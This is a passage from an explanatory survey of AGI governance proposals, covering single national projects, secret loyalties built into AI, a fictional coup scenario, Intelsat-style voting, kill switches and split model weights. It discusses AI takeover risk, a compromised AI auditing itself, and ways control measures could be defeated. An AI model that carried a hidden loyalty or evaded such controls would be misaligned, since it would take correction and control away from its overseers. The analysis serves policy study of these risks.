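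A single project would make it easier to hide a secret loyalty in an AI system. No outside auditor would understand the latest techniques for hiding one as well as the project did, and if the project audited itself, its own compromised AI might do the auditing. With several comparable projects, one developer's systems could monitor another's. If a government bought all its AI from one supplier, any hidden flaw in that supplier's AI would be present everywhere the government used it.

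The paper illustrates this with a fictional "Project Prometheus", which the US government sets up in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI and builds a secret loyalty into the systems that the military later uses. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. In another of the paper's scenarios, the plotter is the president, who controls the project's best hacking tools and uses them against the army's machines.

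In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used part of this argument against private companies, whose chief executives could attempt a coup without their staff's help. But a government project would also automate its research, so its director would need staff just as little. The generals Aschenbrenner relies on to refuse illegal orders would also be a weaker check if a president could command the AI systems directly.

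A government project would be more dangerous than a company in one respect, because its leaders might already command the army that a company executive would face in trying to seize power. The leaders would still have to overcome opposition from soldiers, judges and state governors whom AI had not yet replaced. How long that opposition could hold out would depend on how fast the military automated and how far ahead the project's AI was.

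Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for this period. Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Independent auditors would inspect the models, their training data and preferably the code. Several people would keep a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so they could detect later tampering. Militaries would buy AI from more than one project and would not let any one person command enough of it to stage a coup.

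An AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But the authors don't know how it should decide what is legal when authorities disagree in a constitutional crisis. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but still expect the safeguards to help, because other powerful people could resist their removal and many would-be dictators may act only if an easy opportunity appears. They advise governments to avoid centralising unless other risks make it necessary.

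### Secrecy and political pressure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, worries about secrecy instead. In April 2025, he argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* that neither companies nor governments should develop AGI in secret. If only a small group knew how capable the newest system was, he wrote, few experts could point out mistakes in the group's plan for controlling it. The group would also make decisions for everyone else without their knowledge.

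This conflicts with the demand for tight security, which Kokotajlo also takes seriously. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for a podcast, security experts at major laboratories have given him the same warning about Chinese spies that Harris and Harris reported. A project could reduce the conflict by keeping secret only what a thief could use, such as its weights and algorithms, while telling Congress, auditors and the public what its best system can do and whose orders it follows. A project modeled on the Manhattan Project would probably keep all of this secret.

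Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government ownership would make AI a tool of ordinary politics. Officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would compete for official favour instead of customers. This objection doesn't depend on superintelligence or a coup. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Jimmy Carter put in charge of the agency that regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn found that the agency thoroughly protected the airlines, so he helped to abolish it.

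Thierer also fears for free speech, because he thinks AI could become the most important information technology of the era. He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois, and he expects officials with similar influence over an AI company to pressure it over its models' output. He describes the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage. The government could threaten those broadcasters even though they were private companies, which shows a limit of his argument. Private ownership protects speech better when there are many suppliers and officials have little discretion over them.

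Thierer thinks government control would also weaken the United States against foreign rivals, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner expects. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. But he says little about the dangers that make others want a single project, such as stolen weights or AI that escapes control.

### Whether one project will win anyway

Some supporters of centralisation reply that it will happen anyway, so critics should help design it well. Hadshar and Davidson agree that if a merger were certain, an early, careful one would be better than a late one. They don't think it is certain, and they answer three arguments that it is.

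One of these arguments is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also works against monopolies. Another argument is that national security will force the government to take over. The authors answer that the government could get deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships without merging the developers. Events so far support their view. Dubach found that by May 2026 the government had not even used the Defense Production Act to start the kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted.

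The third argument, which is harder to answer, is that once AI can do AI research, the leading project might improve so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. Hadshar and Davidson would prevent this with outside oversight and a duty to sell cheap access to models close to the best. They would also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective FLOP of its best one. Effective FLOP is a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. If the leader's best model used 10^28 effective FLOP, rivals could buy one trained with 10^27 and build on it.

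The authors think rules like these could make the risk very low if governments implemented them well. But the forced sale would give thieves more targets, because more organisations would hold weights nearly as good as the best. Someone would also have to enforce the rule against the most powerful company in the world before it was far enough ahead to ignore it.

William MacAskill, also at Forethought, argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if nobody stopped it. The project would have to decide whom its AI obeys, and the simplest choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then produced superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm other countries and stop them from building superintelligence themselves. Nobody could force the board to share its power, though it could choose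 to.

On this view, starting with several projects may not matter much, because one of them could soon rule the rest. MacAskill therefore concentrates on who governs the first project. In this scenario, he thinks a government project would be more desirable than a private one, because company boards and shareholders have never had to govern political power and a chief executive might ignore them. He would also prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. He wants the arrangement to be temporary, so that people can design a permanent one later with help from AI.

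He would give each member a fixed share of the votes. If every person had one vote, a country could gain control by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

MacAskill would leave most of the world out of this government. He argues that the United States would not accept a global democracy, and that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a far greater gain than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. He wants the excluded countries to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty.

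MacAskill's argument supports Hadshar and Davidson in one way. He thinks a private company is the kind of project least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over by force. A national project would have no such authority above it. He presents the note as work in progress and says that his recommendations follow only from taking this one scenario seriously, leaving out other considerations. How much weight they deserve depends mainly on how fast and how concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, which nobody knows.

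### If humans don't stay in control

The power-concentration objection assumes that the people in charge of the project can control its AI. One commenter on the 2024 note thought the note's whole argument depended on this assumption. If the AI is likely to take over, the quality of the first project matters far more than the number of projects.

Another commenter compared starting each new AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each draw has a 5% chance of disaster and the draws are independent, three projects have about a 14% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.95³). Davidson replied that one good project might also save the rest, for instance by finding a reliable way to align AI or by producing clear evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than a single project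 with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable knowledge with competitors. Davidson accepted that fewer projects could be better once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

The case for centralising depends heavily on the estimate of takeover risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that centralising cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a human dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 10% should oppose centralising, because it would lower that risk by only 2 points. Someone who puts it at 50% should support centralising, because it would lower the risk by 10 points. At 15%, the reduction is 3 points and the two effects cancel out.

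Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment below 10%, so on these numbers they would oppose centralising. A reader who is more pessimistic about misalignment could disagree with them about the merger while agreeing completely about how dangerous a dictatorship would be.

The assumption that both outcomes are equally bad can also be disputed. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that future AI might live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. A commenter on the version on the forum LessWrong recalled that people there had considered the question before and mostly concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. The balance point in the example rises from 15% to 30% if a dictatorship is twice as bad as an AI takeover, and falls to 7.5% if it is half as bad.

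The reduction of a fifth is just as uncertain. When the commenter pressed the authors on takeover risk, they answered that even someone much more worried about it than they are shouldn't assume that centralising helps, because it might intensify the race with China. Kokotajlo's position shows that the two concerns can go together. He told Rodriguez that for now nobody would control such AI, because the alignment problem is unsolved. He opposes developing it in secret partly because he thinks secrecy would make a loss of control more likely. If a merged project were secretive enough, or alarmed China enough, to cancel the reduction in takeover risk, it would be the worse option in the example at any starting level of risk.

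## 2025 and 2026: plans that divide control among several governments

A coalition of governments can restrain its strongest member only if the others can withhold something that member needs. Some plans from this period try to give the other members that power through voting rules, control over hardware, or cryptography. Others would not create a single project, though people call both kinds of plan a "CERN for AI".

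### What "CERN for AI" means

In Europe, "CERN for AI" usually means a public laboratory. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. It would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The founding members would be European countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent boards of experts would oversee the laboratory's mission and its decisions about scaling and deployment, but a board of representatives from the member countries would keep ultimate control.

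The European Commission says it is already building something similar, and points to its planned supercomputers and research grants. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, disagreed in February 2026 in *The European Commission is playing with words*. They think a real CERN for AI would rest on an international treaty, take only public money, and be independent of companies, single states and the Commission itself. Each member country would send one scientist and one political delegate to the governing body, as CERN's members do. The design by Petropoulos and colleagues would not meet all of these conditions, because it relies on a legal form within the EU and accepts private funding. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have since agreed to set up a much smaller public-private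 venture, the European Future AI Lab. It should open in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought necessary for three years.

A second group of proposals includes countries outside Europe. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers" develop leading models together. These are countries with plenty of AI talent and some computing power, but not enough to keep up with the United States and China alone. By the Blueprint's figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. A bridge power can depend on foreign AI, whose owners might cut it off, or use less AI and fall behind. The Blueprint leaves most questions of governance to the founding states, suggesting only that they oversee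 an appointed leadership with enough freedom to act quickly.

None of these laboratories would be exclusive. Each would add a centre of power to the existing ones, so the objection about concentrating power mostly doesn't apply. If the director of a European laboratory abused the position, American and Chinese developers and the governments that regulate them would still exist. A successful laboratory would also give smaller countries another supplier and another group of experts who could examine American models. But it would add a competitor to the race, and if it stayed a generation behind the leaders, it would do little to restrain them. The Blueprint assumes continued access to advanced chips, most of which American companies sell, so the US government could slow the project by restricting exports.

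Other people use the name "CERN for AI" for something closer to MAGIC. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described a version that would centralise the training of the most advanced models in one facility, supervised by a separate international agency. Only countries that accepted the agency's rules could accumulate large amounts of computing power. Governments have recently shown more interest in an international agency than in a shared facility. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

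Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that the world will at some point need a CERN for AGI to coordinate research on safety. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, goes much further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He proposes that a growing coalition of companies and countries pool their most advanced work. They would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then work together to build AI well beyond human ability. Brundage expects the collaboration to gain such a lead that a reckless rival couldn't catch up. This would have much the same effect as a legal ban on other projects, which he doesn't ask for.

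Brundage admits that this could make the concentration of power much worse. His answer is "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". Governments and the public would help to set the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept, and the most important decisions would need approval from more of the participants. Randomly chosen citizens might make some decisions, because a country with a secret project could otherwise vote to delay the collaboration while it caught up. Brundage compares this arrangement with electricity companies, which are often monopolies but have to serve everyone under rules that governments set. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AGI project, unlike an electricity company, might be able to overpower its regulators.

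### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's argument about world government led him to favour a coalition of democracies. In January 2026 he described such a coalition in much more detail in "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought. The plan includes a draft treaty in plain English, and he expects many of its details to be wrong.

Intelsat was the international organisation that owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. When the United States and its allies founded it in 1964, the United States held 60.1% of the votes and had a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), important decisions needed another 12.5% beyond the American share, so at least some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement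 fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. They had agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new terms capped the American share at 40%.

MacAskill's version would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is just as essential, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

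The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. The project would be mostly exclusive. Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only with the project's permission, and only under checks that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and the project could change it. Non-member countries that respected the limit would count as "in good standing" and receive some shares, cheap access to approved models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

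The plan compromises by giving the other governments real influence over a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. MacAskill thinks Washington would reject anything stricter, but terms that are easier for it to accept also restrain it less. The other founding countries would have some leverage in the negotiations. The Dutch, for example, could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and all of the countries could keep their researchers at home. MacAskill adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would still control most of what happened.

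Intelsat is also a weaker precedent for renegotiation than it seems, because the United States still needed foreign governments after the launch. The satellites were useless without ground stations in other countries. A government with superintelligence might not need its partners for anything. MacAskill's treaty is interim, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The other members might therefore have to negotiate the permanent terms when they had the least to offer.

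### Counting the votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Countries, companies and individuals outside the founding group could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what rules govern its behaviour, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and how to amend the treaty. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, these need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could veto any major decision, because all the other members together have at most 48% of the votes. Any four of the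 other founders could also block one, because only five would be left in favour.

The nine founders together have 67% of the votes (52% + 15%), barely more than the 66.7% they need. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would hold just under 1.9%. If one of them refused, the remaining founders would have about 65.1% and would need votes from outside the founding group.

These sums assume that every share counts in the total. Neither the summary nor the draft treaty makes clear whether that is so, and the American percentage of the vote depends heavily on which shares count. Unsold shares carry no votes, and neither do shares owned by companies. Countries that received free shares without joining might not vote either, because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

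| Shares that count | Total | American share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% |
| Founders' shares and those for countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% |

In the second and third cases, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. Its 52 shares would fall below two-thirds only once more than 78 shares counted. Until then, only the rule about six founders would restrain it, and the draft treaty omits that rule. The treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share, even for amendments, so the United States might be able to rewrite it alone in the project's early years. MacAskill clearly doesn't intend this, because he says major decisions should place meaningful limits on American power. Counting all 100 shares and restoring the founders' rule could fix the problem.

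A harder problem is that ordinary decisions can matter a great deal. The United States makes any decision not on the list of major ones, which seems to include hiring, internal security and the daily running of the data centres. The treaty would forbid an AI loyal to one country or one person, but someone who controlled the staff and the computers would be well placed to build in such a loyalty secretly, and the other members could vote against it only if they found out.

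The nine founding countries also have only about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. India, with more than a sixth, would hold about 1% of the shares unless it bought more. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but accepts it for the sake of feasibility, as he does in his argument about world government. China could join, but as a minor shareholder in a project that its main rival dominates. If it refused, it would have the same reasons to sabotage this project as it would a purely American one.

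MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. In a note to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another version of the plan, he now considers it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a monopoly.

### If the host seizes the data centres

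The project's voting rules would work only while the United States obeyed them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and a president could send troops to seize it once the project had built AGI. MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards against this. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the founders would divide the encrypted model weights among themselves, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine founders agreed.

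One way to divide control is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a cryptographic key. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. The method applies the same idea to a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. The key is one point on the curve, and each founder receives a different point. Any six founders can together reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five learn nothing about it.

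This would protect a model in storage. To use the model, the founders have to unlock it, and whoever controls the building at that moment may be able to copy it. Some chips can keep data encrypted outside a small protected area. But Brundage wrote that people in the field generally considered this impractical for the largest models, which don't fit inside. Splitting the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. If an American company had built the model, its engineers could train another on the seized chips, though that would give the other founders time to respond.

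Kill switches could shorten or prevent this second attempt, depending on how they work. A switch that needs a signal to stop the chips is useless if soldiers cut the cable first. Chips that shut down unless they regularly receive permission from several countries to continue would be safer. The host would then have to defeat the mechanism inside many thousands of chips, perhaps with help from a very capable AI.

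MacAskill doubts that the United States would let other countries hold kill switches for its data centres. He offers a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time. This version is much weaker, because if the United States owned half of the chips and seized power, the others could destroy only their own half, leaving the United States with the rest and no rival of similar size. The draft treaty mentions neither the kill switches nor the split weights, so the founders would have to add both.

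All these safeguards also depend on the other governments noticing the seizure and being willing to act. Troops at a data centre are easy to notice, but a gradual takeover through ordinary decisions might never create an obvious moment to shut the system down. A shutdown would also become more damaging over time. If hospitals, banks and armies in all nine countries relied on the project's AI, the United States would know that any government that switched it off would harm its own people first.

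### A project that only trains and tests

Another approach is to limit what the central project may do. Hadshar and Davidson, who argued in 2024 against merging American developers, also considered a "Pre-Training Project" that might keep some of the benefits of a merger. It would be the only western organisation allowed to increase the computing power used in pre-training. It would also test its models for catastrophic risks, and the law would forbid it from doing almost anything else. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products from them, sell access, and test whether they were safe for particular uses.

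This would prevent a Western race to train the largest models while keeping competition among the companies that sell them. The central project would be closely monitored to check that it stayed within its limits.

However, the restrictions limit the project's business more than its abilities. The project would still do enough further training to produce AI agents for its own AI research. Its staff would therefore control AI that could start an intelligence explosion, before any of the companies had it. A secret loyalty in the base model could also reach every company's customers, because all the companies would adapt the same model.

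A government could also revoke the restrictions. It might let the project do military work in an emergency and then find reasons to extend the permission. When several complete developers exist, a government that wants to merge them has to overcome resistance from their owners and staff. With the Pre-Training Project, the merger has already happened, so the government would only need to change a rule. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that someone still has to work out whether such limits could hold.

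### An off switch for every member

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) relies much less on the central body keeping its own rules. It combines the idea behind MAGIC with Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that states will sabotage AI projects they fear. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few closely monitored sites and develop AI there. The plan models the organisation on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, whose executive could act quickly but answered to member governments and to a parliament that could dismiss it. The organisation could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against its misuse.

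The member states would have their own ways to stop the work. A large minority could vote for a pause against the organisation's wishes. A minority could also switch off the computing equipment remotely. The strategy suggests a threshold of around 30% for this, though it might be higher. At 30%, 12 countries in a body of 40 would be enough. As a last resort, a single state could attack the data centres with missiles, so the organisation would build them far from cities.

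This addresses one weakness of Intelsat for AGI, because no single government could use its votes to protect a dangerous project. It also gives small countries more influence than they would have as minor shareholders. Over time, quotas could divide computing power by population and need.

But many vetoes can paralyse an organisation. Twelve countries might stop the work because they had seen real evidence of danger, or because they wanted a larger quota. A higher threshold would make such blackmail harder, but it would also make it easier for a corrupt leadership to stay in power by bribing or frightening enough governments. The remote switches would also be a target for hackers, since anyone who took control of them could halt most of the world's advanced AI.

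The missile option would distribute power far less equally than the voting rules, because only a few states could destroy a well-defended site in another country. A strike on the territory of a nuclear power could also start a nuclear war. The strategy's author thinks a late, gradual escalation would probably not go that far, but is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm. The threat also has to stay credible after the organisation has built AGI. The author estimates that even the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage, which would give other countries time to act. If an intelligence explosion shortened that period to months, the organisation might be able to defend its data centres before the members agreed that they had reason to attack.
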